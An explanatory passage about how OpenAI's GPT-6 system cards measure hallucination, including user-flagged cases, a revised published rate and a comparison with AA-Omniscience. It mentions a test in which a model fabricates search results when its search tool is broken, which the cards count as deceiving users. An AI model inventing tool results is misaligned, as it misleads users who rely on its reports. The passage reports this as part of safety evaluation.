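OpenAI's newer system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, approach hallucination differently. The hallucination sections of *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) cover performance in cases that users flagged. These cases help check whether a new model repeats old mistakes, but they are not a random sample of what people ask. Both cards also include a test with a broken search tool, which they list under deceptive interactions with users, so an invented search result is treated as deception rather than as an ordinary factual error.

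Published rates can also change after release. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra in its launch announcement, then changed it to 2% within hours. It also changed the figure for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the models' performance.

GPT-6 Astra's rate on AA-Omniscience was 50%, about 25 times OpenAI's revised figure. The two numbers come from different tests, so a model that rarely misleads people in everyday use can still have a high rate on AA-Omniscience.
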